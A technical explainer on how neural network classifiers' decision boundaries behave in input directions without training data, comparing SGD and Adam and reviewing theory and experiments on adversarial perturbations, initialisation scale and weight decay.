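# How neural network decision boundaries extend into directions with no training data, and how SGD and Adam differ

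## Background: decision boundaries, data-free directions, SGD and Adam

A classifier assigns each input to one of several classes, and its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the assigned class changes. Training constrains that boundary only where there are data, and most real data sets fill a small part of the space of possible inputs. A trained neural network still assigns a class to every point in the rest of the space. Researchers care about this empty part because, in practice, a small deliberate change can push an image into it and change the image's class, and because a classifier in use eventually receives inputs unlike its training data.

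In the simplest case, every training point lies on the horizontal axis of the plane, at a position (x₁, 0), with label +1 where x₁ is positive and −1 where it is negative. A linear classifier computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and outputs the sign. Since x₂ is zero for every training point, only w₁ affects the result on the data. With weights (1, 0), the boundary is the vertical axis, and moving the point (2, 0) vertically never changes its class. With weights (1, 10), the boundary still passes through the origin but has a slope of −0.1, so moving (2, 0) down by 0.2 is enough to reach it. Both classifiers have the same training loss, so the data give no reason to prefer one over the other.

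Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, trained a small neural network on seven points on a line until it classified them all correctly by a fixed margin. They did this once with default settings, once from smaller random starting weights and once with a penalty on large weights. In the direction perpendicular to the line, the boundary came close to the points in the default run but lay much further away in the other two.

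So the training method determines what the data leave open. Its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well is usually called implicit bias. Some writers use "inductive bias" more broadly. Quintin, in a roundup of alignment papers on the forum LessWrong, uses it for every factor that makes training favour some types of model, including the network's architecture. Changing only the optimiser can visibly change the boundary. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer networks on the same artificial clusters of points, and gradient descent produced a straight boundary while Adam produced a bent one.

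### The network, the loss and the update rules

Much of the theory concerns a two-layer ReLU network,

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x),

where the input x is a list of d numbers. Each hidden unit i takes the dot product of the input with its weight vector wᵢ and replaces a negative result by zero. This operation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The network multiplies each result by an output weight uᵢ and adds them up. Labels y are +1 or −1, the predicted class is the sign of N(x), and the decision boundary is the set where N(x) = 0. As long as the same units stay active N is linear, so the boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks. Melamed and colleagues draw each starting weight in wᵢ from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, a standard choice. The initialisation scale is the typical size of these random weights before training.

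The logistic loss on one training example is log(1 + e^(−yN(x))). It is close to zero when N(x) is large and has the right sign, but it never reaches zero, so training keeps changing the weights after every example is on the correct side. What can still grow at that stage is the margin, meaning how far the training points are from misclassification relative to a stated norm of the weights (which norm depends on the optimiser). The gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is

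−y uᵢ x / (1 + e^(yN(x)))

if unit i is active on x, and zero otherwise. It is a multiple of the input itself. For an image, the gradient on the weight attached to pixel j is therefore proportional to the value of pixel j.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a batch of training examples, averages their gradients into g, and moves all weights with a common step size η:

w ← w − ηg.

Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014), keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. At step t it computes

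m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ), v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ)

w ← w − α m̂/(√v̂ + ε).

Both averages start at zero, so they are too small in the early steps, and the third line corrects this. The stability constant ε prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba's default values are α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸.

If the gradient on a weight has the same value g at every step, then m = (1 − β₁ᵗ)g and v = (1 − β₂ᵗ)g², so the corrected averages are g and g², and Adam changes the weight by −αg/(|g| + ε). When |g| is much larger than ε, this is a step of about α against the sign of the gradient, as in signGD, which is gradient descent that uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate. Adam therefore moves a weight with gradient 1 and a weight with gradient 0.001 almost equally far, whereas SGD would move the first 1,000 times as far as the second. The constant ε matters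 only for very small gradients. A gradient of 10⁻⁸, equal to ε, gives a step of α/2, much smaller gradients give proportionally smaller steps, and a gradient that has always been zero gives no step.

Real gradients fluctuate from batch to batch, which shortens Adam's steps. Balles and Hennig (2017), in *Dissecting Adam*, left out ε and rewrote Adam's step as sign(m)/√(1 + r), where r estimates the gradient's variance divided by its squared mean. The step is the same as signGD's when r = 0 and half as long when r = 3.

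How well signGD approximates Adam depends on the comparison. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) treats Adam as primarily a scaled form of sign descent with momentum, and *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026) finds that sign descent is a better model of Adam than natural gradient descent is. But *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* (2023) reports that sign descent can do worse than plain SGD with small batches, and becomes competitive with Adam when each step uses the full training set. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (Orvieto and Gower, 2025) compared the methods on language models with 160 million parameters, using perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better. SGD reached 53.62, the sign of the raw gradient 36.78, the sign of the gradient's running average 23.23, and Adam 21.86. Using the sign of the running average therefore gave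 about 96% of Adam's improvement over SGD, though Adam reached the same quality with three quarters of the training budget. These results concern how well the optimisers reduce the loss, so they are only indirect evidence that signGD and Adam put the boundary in the same place. A theorem about signGD needs a separate check before anyone applies it to Adam.

Muon, a newer optimiser, extends the idea of a sign from single numbers to whole weight matrices. *Clarifying Shampoo* (2026) describes it as the matrix sign of the gradient's running average, which means Muon keeps the directions in which that matrix acts and makes its strengths in those directions (the singular values) about equal. Weight decay, which practitioners can add to any of these optimisers, shrinks every weight a little at each step, whether or not the data provide a gradient.

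### Black, white and faintly noisy pixels

A data-free direction is a direction in input space along which the training inputs do not vary. Papers often discuss these directions together with ones along which the inputs vary very little, and they do not always distinguish inputs that are zero from inputs that are constant but nonzero. The gradient formula above gives a different result in each case. For example, the inputs might be greyscale images with values from 0 for black to 1 for white.

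Suppose one pixel is black in every training image. Its value is always 0, so the gradient on its weights is also 0. Without weight decay, SGD and Adam both leave those weights at their random initial values. The weights don't affect the network's output on the training images, but they do contribute to it on a new image where the pixel is brighter. Geometrically, the pixel's direction is at right angles to the training span, the set of all linear combinations of the training inputs.

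A pixel that is white in every training image is also data-free, because it never varies, but its weights do train. The pixel adds its weight times 1 to each hidden unit's sum, so the weight acts as a bias (a trainable constant that does not depend on the input) and receives the same gradient. Training has therefore adjusted the amount that darkening this pixel in a new image removes from the sum, but not the amount that brightening the black pixel adds. Preprocessing can turn either case into the other. Subtracting each pixel's average makes the white pixel zero. Rescaling all values from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1 gives the black pixel the constant value −1, and its weights then train. A result about zero inputs may therefore stop applying to the same images after routine rescaling.

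The faintly noisy pixel varies by about 0.01 around black. This makes it a low-variance direction: the inputs vary along it, but much less than along others. Its gradients are small but not zero, and SGD and signGD respond to them differently. Suppose the small variation correlates with the class, with one class at (1, 0.01) and the other at (−1, −0.01), and we train a linear classifier from zero weights. Every gradient is a multiple of (1, 0.01), so SGD arrives at weights in the ratio 100 to 1, while signGD arrives at equal weights. Both classify the two points correctly, but moving the point (1, 0.01) to the boundary by changing only the faint coordinate requires a shift of about 100 in the SGD solution and 1.01 in the signGD solution.

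If the pixel's variation is noise unrelated to the class, its gradients change sign from batch to batch, which makes the pixel's weight jitter. Under SGD the jitter is proportional to the amplitude of the noise, but under Adam the amplitude hardly matters as long as the gradient stays well above ε. This is because a constant factor in the gradient cancels out of m̂/√v̂, as Kingma and Ba point out.

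### Adversarial perturbations and how to measure them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give the wrong answer. For images, the perturbations of interest are barely visible to a person. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), an early account of them, tentatively suggested that the misclassified inputs might form pockets that have very low probability yet lie close to almost every test image, much as there is a rational number close to every real number. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed the errors instead to the nearly linear behaviour of networks. In a linear model, many tiny changes to the input, each with the sign of the corresponding weight, add up to a large change in the output.

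Whether a perturbation is small depends on how its size is measured, and three norms are common. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. If every pixel of a 784-pixel image changes by 0.01, the perturbation has size 0.28 in ℓ2, 0.01 in ℓ∞ and 7.84 in ℓ1. If only one pixel changes, and it changes by 1, the size is 1 in all three norms.

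The choice of norm affects which classifiers look fragile. For a linear classifier with score s = w·x, the distance to the boundary is |s|/‖w‖₂ in ℓ2, |s|/‖w‖₁ in ℓ∞ and |s|/‖w‖∞ in ℓ1. A classifier with many small weights is therefore easy to attack in ℓ∞ and hard to attack in ℓ1. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call ℓ∞ a reasonable but arbitrary choice, since changing one corner pixel has the same ℓ∞ size as changing every pixel by that amount. They use ℓ2, as do Melamed and colleagues.

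The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It starts at a random point within the allowed distance of the input and repeatedly takes small steps that increase the loss. When distance is measured in ℓ∞, each step follows the sign of the gradient. If a step goes beyond the allowed distance, PGD projects the result back to the nearest permitted point.

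Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly after an attack of a stated size, and the percentage depends on that size. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) examined a digit classifier trained against PGD attacks of size 0.3. Larger attacks were expected to succeed, and attempts to retrain the network against them did not work. Robust accuracy can also be high because of gradient masking, where the attack's gradients are uninformative even though there are misclassified inputs nearby. This can easily happen with the logistic loss. When N(x) is very large, the factor 1/(1 + e^(yN(x))) rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, and an attack that relies on it has no direction to follow.

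### The manifold picture and boundary tilting

Researchers commonly assume that natural data lie on or near a manifold, a possibly curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. An off-manifold perturbation moves an input away from that surface. A misclassification caused by such a perturbation is especially awkward because the perturbation brings the input no closer to any example of the other class.

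Melamed and colleagues tested whether image data lie near a low-dimensional linear subspace using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much the data vary along each. On MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, 86 components hold 90% of the variance and 153 hold 95%. On CIFAR-10, which consists of small colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each, 98 components hold 90% and 216 hold 95%. Most directions therefore have low variance, but this doesn't show that most are data-free, because the other 631 MNIST components still share 5% of the variance. Some MNIST directions are empty, though. Tanay and Griffin took the 3s and 7s, set aside the direction that joins the two class averages, sorted the remaining 783 by variance into 27 blocks of 29, and identified the last five blocks, or 145 directions, as flat.

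The same 2016 paper introduced the idea that boundaries tilt along low-variance directions. Tanay and Griffin start from the nearest-centroid classifier, whose boundary bisects the line between the two class averages at right angles. They then rotate a boundary towards some direction z and count how many inputs change class. If the data have zero variance along z, no inputs change class. If the variance along z is a millionth of the variance along the direction the classifier started from, and the data are normally distributed, rotating the weight vector from 9 to 81 degrees towards z reclassifies only 0.2% of inputs. The rotation barely changes accuracy, but it leaves the boundary very close to the data. Their algebra for the zero-variance case drops the data's component along z. This is correct for the black pixel, but with the white pixel the same rotation would add a constant to every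 score, which the bias would have to offset.

Their experiments used support vector machines, linear classifiers that maximise the margin, with adjustable regularisation (a penalty on large weights). In an artificial problem, each image had a noisy left half and a right half that was black in one class and white in the other. After they replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, the regularised classifier deviated from the nearest-centroid direction by about 3 degrees. The unregularised classifier fitted every corrupted image and deviated by about 87 degrees, and barely visible perturbations could make it misclassify images. On the MNIST 3s and 7s, the deviation rose from about 4 degrees under the strongest regularisation to about 83 degrees under the weakest.

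Preprocessing could make this far worse. PCA whitening rescales all components to equal variance, and in one run it amplified rounding errors in components that should have been zero. The resulting classifier had a test error of only 1.5%, but perturbations of length around 10⁻¹⁸ changed its predictions. It therefore helps to check how later rescaling affects any direction treated as empty.

Tanay and Griffin suggested that overfitting causes a nonlinear form of the same tilting in deep networks. Their evidence was that the perturbations that fooled their overfitted linear classifiers looked fine-grained and noisy, like those that fool deep networks. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later conjectured that adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, removes the tilt. The linear experiments are a poor guide to how networks behave along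 flat directions. The support vector machines never tilted along the flat MNIST directions, because there was no variation to overfit. But a neural network starts with random weights in those directions too, so its boundary can be tilted there before training begins.

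## A two-layer network trained by SGD on data confined to a subspace

Without weight decay, SGD leaves the random starting weights unchanged in every direction at right angles to the training span. The gradient from one example is a multiple of the input, so every SGD update to a hidden unit's weight vector wᵢ is a weighted sum of training inputs, and so is the total of all updates. After T steps,

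wᵢ(T) = wᵢ(0) + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ,

where the xⱼ are the training inputs and the numbers aᵢⱼ depend on how training went. Now take a direction v at right angles to the training span, so that v·xⱼ = 0 for every j. Taking the dot product of both sides with v gives

v·wᵢ(T) = v·wᵢ(0).

The part of wᵢ orthogonal to the training span therefore stays at its random initial value, regardless of training length, step size or batch order. Below, ŵᵢ denotes this frozen part.

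Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi used seven training points on the diagonal from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). Every input is a multiple of (1, 1), so every update adds the same amount to both weights of a unit. A unit that starts at (0.3, −0.5) might end at (2.3, 1.5). Both weights have changed, but SGD has preserved the difference between them, 0.8. SGD preserves an individual weight only when the data-free direction lies along a single input coordinate, as it does for a pixel that is always black.

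The argument still holds under several changes to the set-up. Momentum adds up past gradients, which also lie in the training span. Training the output weights uᵢ changes only the numbers aᵢⱼ. In a deeper fully connected network, the gradient on each first-layer unit is still a number times the input. The argument does not hold in general for Adam, which divides each coordinate of the update by a different number and can therefore move the update out of the span.

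### The slope away from the data

Melamed and colleagues analyzed how the frozen parts affect the trained network. They assume that all data lie in a linear subspace of the d-dimensional input space, which leaves ℓ dimensions without data (this ℓ is unrelated to the one in ℓ2). The network has m hidden units and no bias terms, and it is trained on the logistic loss by gradient descent or SGD. The first-layer weights are initialized with variance 1/d. The output weights are randomly set to +1/√m or −1/√m and are not trained. The theorems place no condition on the number of training points, their arrangement within the subspace or their labels.

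The gradient of N with respect to the input gives the rate at which the output changes as an input x₀ in the subspace moves off it. For a ReLU network this gradient is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the units active at x₀, so its component off the subspace is the sum of uᵢŵᵢ over the same units.

Let k be the number of active units. Whether a unit is active depends on wᵢ·x₀, and ŵᵢ contributes nothing to that product because x₀ lies in the subspace. The frozen parts had no influence on training either. So even in the fully trained network, the frozen parts of the active units are k independent random vectors. Each coordinate of the sum then has variance k/(md), and the squared length of the sum, over ℓ coordinates, is kℓ/(md) on average. Melamed and colleagues prove that the length is at least

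√(kℓ/2md)

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16).

For images with d = 784 pixels that lie in a 32-dimensional subspace, ℓ is 752. With half of the hidden units active, the slope off the subspace is typically 0.69, and the chance that it is below √(0.5 × 752/(2 × 784)), or about 0.49, is less than 10⁻²⁰. If the slope stayed constant, an input with output 5 would typically reach the boundary after moving a distance of about 7. This is about a quarter of the length of an input whose 784 coordinates all have size 1, which is 28.

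That figure applies to the steepest direction. Along a randomly chosen direction with no training data, the slope is typically about 27 times smaller. Random noise off the subspace is therefore much less likely to change the class than a deliberate perturbation of the same length.

### One perturbation direction for every input

A steep slope at x₀ does not prove that the boundary is near, because hidden units switch on and off as the input moves, and the slope changes with them. Melamed and colleagues therefore construct a perturbation and prove that it works. For an input of class +1 it is

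z = α (Σ ŵᵢ over units with uᵢ < 0 − Σ ŵᵢ over units with uᵢ > 0),

and for an input of class −1 it points the opposite way. The number α sets the length and depends on x₀, but the direction does not. One direction and its opposite are enough to flip the predicted class of any point in the subspace, including points that were not in the training set.

The proof tracks how moving by z changes each unit's sum. The change, ŵᵢ·z, has two parts. The first is α‖ŵᵢ‖² if uᵢ is negative and −α‖ŵᵢ‖² if uᵢ is positive. The second comes from the products of ŵᵢ with all the other frozen parts, which are small because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Leaving out α, the first part has size about ℓ/d and the second roughly √(ℓm)/d, so the first is larger for every unit when ℓ is much larger than m. Units with negative output weights then get larger sums and units with positive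 output weights get smaller ones, and neither change can raise the output. The units with negative output weights that were already active lower it by a guaranteed amount, and α is large enough for them to take the output from N(x₀) to −N(x₀) or below.

The gradient direction would not work for this proof because it sums over only the active units. As the input moves in that direction, an inactive unit with a positive output weight could switch on and cancel the effect.

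The perturbation has length

‖z‖ ≤ 8√2 |N(x₀)| (m/k′) √(d/ℓ),

where k′ is the number of active units whose output weight has the opposite sign to the predicted class. If k′ is a fixed share of the units and ℓ a fixed share of the dimensions, the length is at most a constant times |N(x₀)|. The theorem holds with probability at least 1 − 5(me^(−ℓ/16) + 1/√d), provided that

ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d).

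This condition is restrictive. With d = 784, a network with three hidden units needs 567 data-free dimensions, one with four needs 906, and one with 100 needs about 50,000. Only 752 are available, so the theorem covers at most three units. Even for three units, it guarantees its result with a probability of only 82%. If one of them is active and opposes the predicted class, the bound on the perturbation's length is about 35 times |N(x₀)|, so an output of 1 allows a perturbation longer than the input. Melamed and colleagues call the condition a technical limitation of their proof. For networks of practical width, the theorem is a guide to how the perturbation scales, and the evidence that such perturbations exist comes from experiments.

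A later paper, *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024), covers wide networks. It keeps the linear subspace and the fixed output weights but replaces the ordinary ReLU with a smooth activation whose slope never falls to zero, such as a smoothed leaky ReLU (which passes on a fraction of a negative sum). It assumes that the width is at least proportional to the number of data-free dimensions, and that these make up a fixed share of all dimensions. The network's slope off the subspace then barely changes along any data-free perturbation much shorter than the square root of the number of data-free dimensions, so dividing the output by the slope, as in the example above, gives a fair estimate of the distance to the boundary.

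### Longer training moves the boundary away, but slowly

The frozen parts stay put while the output on the training data keeps growing, so the boundary does recede as training continues. The simplest case is a network with one training example x of class +1. If the same units stay active, each step of gradient descent adds

η (k/m) ‖x‖² / (1 + e^N)

to the output N. Once N is well above zero, each further unit of output takes about e ≈ 2.7 times as many steps as the one before, and N grows like the logarithm of the number of steps. The slope off the subspace remains the same, so the distance to the boundary grows logarithmically too. In the example with 784 pixels, ten times as much training adds about 2.3 to the output and about 3.3 to the distance.

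Melamed and colleagues use the same decay to argue that training effectively stops when the smallest correct output on the training set reaches the order of log²(d). For d = 784 this is about 44, where the factor 1/(1 + e^N) is below 10⁻¹⁹. In practice training ends long before that. Points further from the boundary within the subspace can have larger outputs, which need longer perturbations to change their sign.

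If the output weights also train, the boundary recedes even more slowly. Late in training both layers grow at about the same rate, and since the output depends on their product, each grows roughly as √N. The slope off the subspace is a sum of frozen parts multiplied by output weights, so it also grows as √N. The distance to the boundary therefore grows as N/√N = √N, or about the square root of the logarithm of the training time, which is too slow for longer training to be a practical way to make a network robust off the data.

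### Smaller starting weights and L2 regularisation

Shrinking the frozen parts is more effective. Moving an input off the subspace by v affects the network only by adding ŵᵢ·v to the sum at each unit i. If every ŵᵢ were a third as large and nothing else changed, v would have to be three times as long to produce the same output, so the boundary would be three times as far away in every data-free direction.

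A smaller initialisation scale reduces the slope off the subspace. Melamed and colleagues show that if the first-layer weights start with standard deviation β instead of 1/√d, this slope is at most β√(2kℓ/m) with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). Setting β = 1/(d√2), which is about 40 times smaller than the standard scale for d = 784, makes the bound at most 1/√d, or 0.036. An input with output 1 then has to move about 28 to reach the decision boundary, a distance comparable to its own length. A smaller β also shrinks the initial weights inside the training span. Training can rebuild them, but the network may then learn a somewhat different function on the data.

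The other remedy is L2 regularisation, which adds ½λΣ‖wᵢ‖² to the loss. The gradient of this term is λwᵢ, so each step multiplies the frozen part by 1 − ηλ. Inside the training span the data keep pushing the weights back up, but off it nothing opposes the shrinkage. After T steps,

ŵᵢ(T) = (1 − ηλ)^T ŵᵢ(0).

SGD without momentum takes 78,200 steps to make 200 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 128. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, those steps shrink the frozen part to 0.99995^78,200, or about 2%, of its initial size. For d = 784, this brings the slope under 1/√d, which requires the frozen part to be below 2.5% of its initial size.

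How much of the frozen part remains depends on the training schedule. After only 1,000 steps at the same settings, 95% would remain. If a schedule halves the average step size over the 78,200 steps, about 14% remains. Momentum of 0.9 makes the effective step about ten times larger, so at the original constant η practically nothing would remain. A long SGD run with ordinary weight decay can therefore erase the initial weights off the span, while a short run, or one without decay, leaves most of them in place.

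### What the experiments found

The experiments of Melamed and colleagues are a useful check on their theory because they depart from its assumptions in several ways. For the seven points on the diagonal, the researchers used 100 hidden units, added bias terms and trained both layers until every training point had an output of at least 0.3 with the correct sign. With only one data-free dimension for 100 units, the theorem about universal perturbations implies nothing about this network. The boundary still came close to the points in the default run, but either dividing the starting weights by 3 or adding an L2 penalty with λ = 0.005 moved it away. A network with five layers of width 100 showed the same pattern on the same points.

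In another experiment, networks were trained on 25 points arranged in a grid on a plane in three-dimensional space. With 400 hidden units and default settings, the boundary again passed close to the points in the direction off the plane. Dividing the starting weights by 3 or adding an L2 penalty of 0.005 made the boundary almost perpendicular to the plane, so moving an input straight off the plane hardly brought it any closer to the boundary.

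Another version of this experiment used 4,000 hidden units and placed the grid at height 0.5 above the origin. The third coordinate was therefore constant but not zero, like a pixel that is white in every image. The training inputs then spanned the whole space, so no part of a weight vector was frozen. Smaller starting weights and L2 regularisation still moved the boundary away, but the frozen-weight argument can't explain why. This version was intended only to show a milder effect that is easier to see in a plot.

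The most informative tests used 784 input dimensions. One data set was random points from a 28-dimensional sphere. The other was MNIST digits projected onto their 32 leading principal components, leaving 752 dimensions without data, as in the worked example. Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks after dividing only the first layer's initial weights by various factors, then attacked 200 randomly chosen points with PGD. They ran the attack within the data subspace, perpendicular to it, and without restriction.

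As the starting weights became smaller, the perpendicular attacks needed longer perturbations, while attacks within the subspace needed about the same length. The theory predicts this, since only the frozen parts determine how the network responds to perpendicular perturbations. The unrestricted attacks also needed longer perturbations, which suggests that they had been using data-free directions. PGD doesn't always find the shortest perturbation, so the measured lengths are upper limits on the distance to the boundary. The projection also removed the small variation that real digits have in the other 752 dimensions.

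An informal experiment with unprojected MNIST digits shows a similar leftover of the initial weights. Skycak, in *Intuiting Adversarial Examples in Neural Networks via a Simple Computational Experiment*, trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 64 units and computed the input image that would most activate individual neurons. For a first-layer neuron, this image is a picture of its weights. The images looked like random noise, even though the network classified digits properly. When he averaged the training images, weighted by how strongly each one activated the neuron, the results looked much more like what he had expected a digit detector to respond to. Overlaying a 7 with the noise image for a neuron that detects 0 made the network classify the 7 as a 0. Skycak's explanation is that training refines a neuron's response on the digits and changes it little elsewhere. The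 experiment illustrates this explanation but does not test it, because he does not name the optimiser and noise-like weights could also come from fitting low-variance directions.

### The gap between data dimension and input dimension

The factor √(d/ℓ) in the perturbation bound means that vulnerability increases with the share of dimensions that are free of data. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, base their explanation of adversarial examples on the gap between the number of input dimensions and the number in which the data vary. They estimate that, around a typical image, the data vary in 13 to 38 dimensions for MNIST and 9 to 32 for CIFAR-10, depending on the method. Both ranges are far below the number of input dimensions.

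Their theory, however, uses a different kind of data, in which the training points form K clusters. Within each cluster, the signal varies in the same p dimensions. Each cluster also has its own random offset, which points partly into the ℓ remaining dimensions, so the data differ between clusters in those dimensions but vary within a cluster only by a little noise. A network can use the offsets to tell the classes apart, so training gives it weights in those dimensions. These weights contribute nearly the same amount for all ordinary inputs from one cluster, much as a bias would, and Haldar and colleagues call them volatile biases. An attacker can change the inputs that these weights multiply.

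They analyse a two-layer ReLU network after its training has converged, with both layers trained. If τ is the typical size of the offsets per coordinate and c the smaller class's share of the clusters, an off-manifold perturbation that changes the class has length of order at most

p / (cτ√(Kℓ)) in ℓ2 and p√(2 log 2ℓ) / (cτℓ) in ℓ∞.

In the theory, τ² can be at most of order p/d. At that size, the ℓ2 bound falls as the gap widens and then levels off, while the ℓ∞ bound goes to zero because the perturbation spreads over more pixels.

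Haldar and colleagues attribute the vulnerability that Melamed and colleagues found to finite training and large starting weights, and argue that it disappears at convergence. They rely on a theorem by Lyu and Li about gradient descent on the logistic loss. Once the loss is small enough, the weights, divided by their overall norm, converge to a solution in which every first-layer weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs. Such a vector has no component orthogonal to the training span.

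This is correct for the normalised weights and consistent with the freezing. The frozen part keeps its absolute size while the trained part grows without limit, so the ratio of frozen to trained goes to zero. Because the growth is logarithmic, the ratio falls so slowly that the frozen part can still matter at the end of any realistic training run without weight decay. Haldar and colleagues accept that the initial weights remain a factor in practice, and dispute only that they are the main cause.

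The remedies affect the two mechanisms differently. In simulations with 1,000 points from a 100-dimensional signal, Haldar and colleagues tried a small initialisation and weight decay. Each made the network slightly more robust, but the vulnerability off the manifold stayed about the same. This fits their account, because the offsets lie in the span of the training data, where training keeps rebuilding the weights. Shrinking the initial weights protects against perturbations at right angles to all the data, but it does much less in directions where the classes differ by small but consistent amounts, and real images have many such directions.

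Their image experiments agree with the prediction about the gap but do not isolate a cause. Adding a grey border to MNIST digits, which enlarges the input without adding information, made a convolutional network easier to attack. But a convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so it has no separate weights for the border that could stay frozen. The border also gives the attacker more pixels to change.

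In another experiment, Haldar and colleagues trained networks to tell dogs from churches in images 64, 128 and 320 pixels on a side. The number of input values rose from 12,288 to 307,200, while one estimate of the data's dimension rose only from 29 to 31. All the networks reached about 99% accuracy, but those trained at higher resolutions were more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks. The experiment used Adam, so this result isn't direct evidence about SGD.

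*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports a similar trend in larger experiments. On one data set, the mean squared change per pixel needed for a misclassification fell from 0.00067 for images 64 pixels on a side to 0.000043 for images 400 pixels on a side, a factor of about 15. But the larger images have 39 times as many pixels, so the perturbation's total ℓ2 length did not fall. The paper leaves open whether the trend comes from high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real data or properties of neural networks.

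Data-free directions can't account for all adversarial examples. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites earlier findings of adversarial examples on the data manifold as evidence that the off-manifold explanation is incomplete. In the 784-dimensional experiments, attacks within the data subspace also succeeded, and smaller starting weights hardly affected them.

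### Curved data manifolds

Melamed and colleagues end with an open problem about data on a curved manifold. They ask under what conditions on the manifold, the data and the network a small adversarial perturbation exists perpendicular to the manifold at a given point. They proved the case in which the manifold is a linear subspace, where the perpendicular directions are the same at every point.

The proof relies on part of each weight vector staying unchanged during training, which no longer holds when the data are curved. For example, data on a circle around the origin of the plane are locally one-dimensional, but together they span the plane. The direction perpendicular to the circle at one point runs along the circle a quarter of the way round. Other training examples therefore provide gradients in that direction, so no part of any weight vector is left unchanged. A proof for curved data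 would have to show that the network is still steep in the perpendicular direction at x₀ after training has changed the weights in that direction.

The problem still appears to be open in October 2026. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* also assumes a linear subspace. Haldar and colleagues model clusters as flat pieces with the same orientation, so apart from noise, the perpendicular directions are the same everywhere. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) extends the theory to convolutional architectures, but only with random weights, so it does not cover the effect of training.

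For trained image classifiers, whose data presumably lie on a curved set rather than in a subspace, the evidence is empirical. For example, *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports 50 mutually perpendicular adversarial directions for each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images.

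## Adam on the same kind of data, and what remains of the initial weights

Unlike SGD, Adam can move weights out of the span of the training data, because it rescales each coordinate of an update separately. Its effect on the initial weights therefore depends on how the data lie relative to the coordinate axes.

If a data-free direction is one of the input axes, as with the pixel that is black in every training image, Adam leaves its weights at their initial values, as SGD does. Melamed and colleagues' lower bound on the slope off the data also holds for Adam in this case, because their proof requires only that the frozen parts are still random and had no influence on training.

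Whether Adam changes the weights in the empty directions depends on how the data is rotated. Melamed and colleagues projected MNIST digits onto 32 principal components but gave them to the network as pixels, so the 752 empty directions were mixtures of many pixels. If the network had received the 784 principal components as its inputs, 752 of them would have been zero in every image. The two versions contain the same information, and SGD behaves the same way on both, because rotating the inputs only rotates the normally distributed starting weights. Adam would leave 752 weights per hidden unit unchanged in the rotated version, but would generally change the weights in every direction in the pixel version.

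### A data line at an angle to the axes

In a simple example, a linear classifier with score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ starts with zero weights and has two training points, (2, 1) with label +1 and (−2, −1) with label −1. The training span is the line through the two points. The data-free direction is perpendicular to it, along (1, −2).

Every gradient is a negative multiple of (2, 1), so gradient descent ends with weights proportional to (2, 1). The score of the point (2, 1) is then proportional to 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. Moving the point by t in the direction (1, −2) changes the score by 2t − 2t = 0, so the point never reaches the boundary.

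SignGD adds the same amount to both weights at each step and ends with weights proportional to (1, 1). With weights (1, 1), the point's score is 3, and moving the point by t(1, −2) changes the score by t − 2t = −t. The point reaches the boundary at (5, −5), when t = 3, after travelling 3√5 ≈ 6.7 units.

Adam gives the same result as signGD here if ε is negligible. Each gradient is a multiple of (2, 1), so the coordinates of the running average m are in the ratio 2 to 1, and so are those of √v. The ratio cancels when Adam divides m by √v, so both weights move equally far, whatever the batch size.

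The shortest distance to the boundary in any direction is about the same for both classifiers, 2.24 units for gradient descent and 2.12 for signGD. The difference is in where the boundary runs further out. For a data line at an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees to the horizontal axis, and a point at distance r from the origin, the distance to signGD's boundary perpendicular to the data is

r (cos θ + sin θ) / |cos θ − sin θ|.

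At 45 degrees the denominator is zero, so the distance is infinite and the point never reaches the boundary. The seven diagonal points of Melamed and colleagues lie at exactly this angle, so on their data Adam stays within the training span, as SGD does. As the angle falls towards zero, the distance falls to r, but at exactly zero it is infinite again because the second weight has no gradient. SignGD therefore learns a very different boundary when the data line is tilted by one degree than when it isn't tilted.

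Longer training slowly moves the boundary away from the data under SGD with random starting weights, but not under signGD. Both weights of the signGD solution grow in proportion, so the distance stays at 6.7 whether training runs for ten steps or a million. The same is true under Adam until the gradients become small enough for ε to affect the updates.

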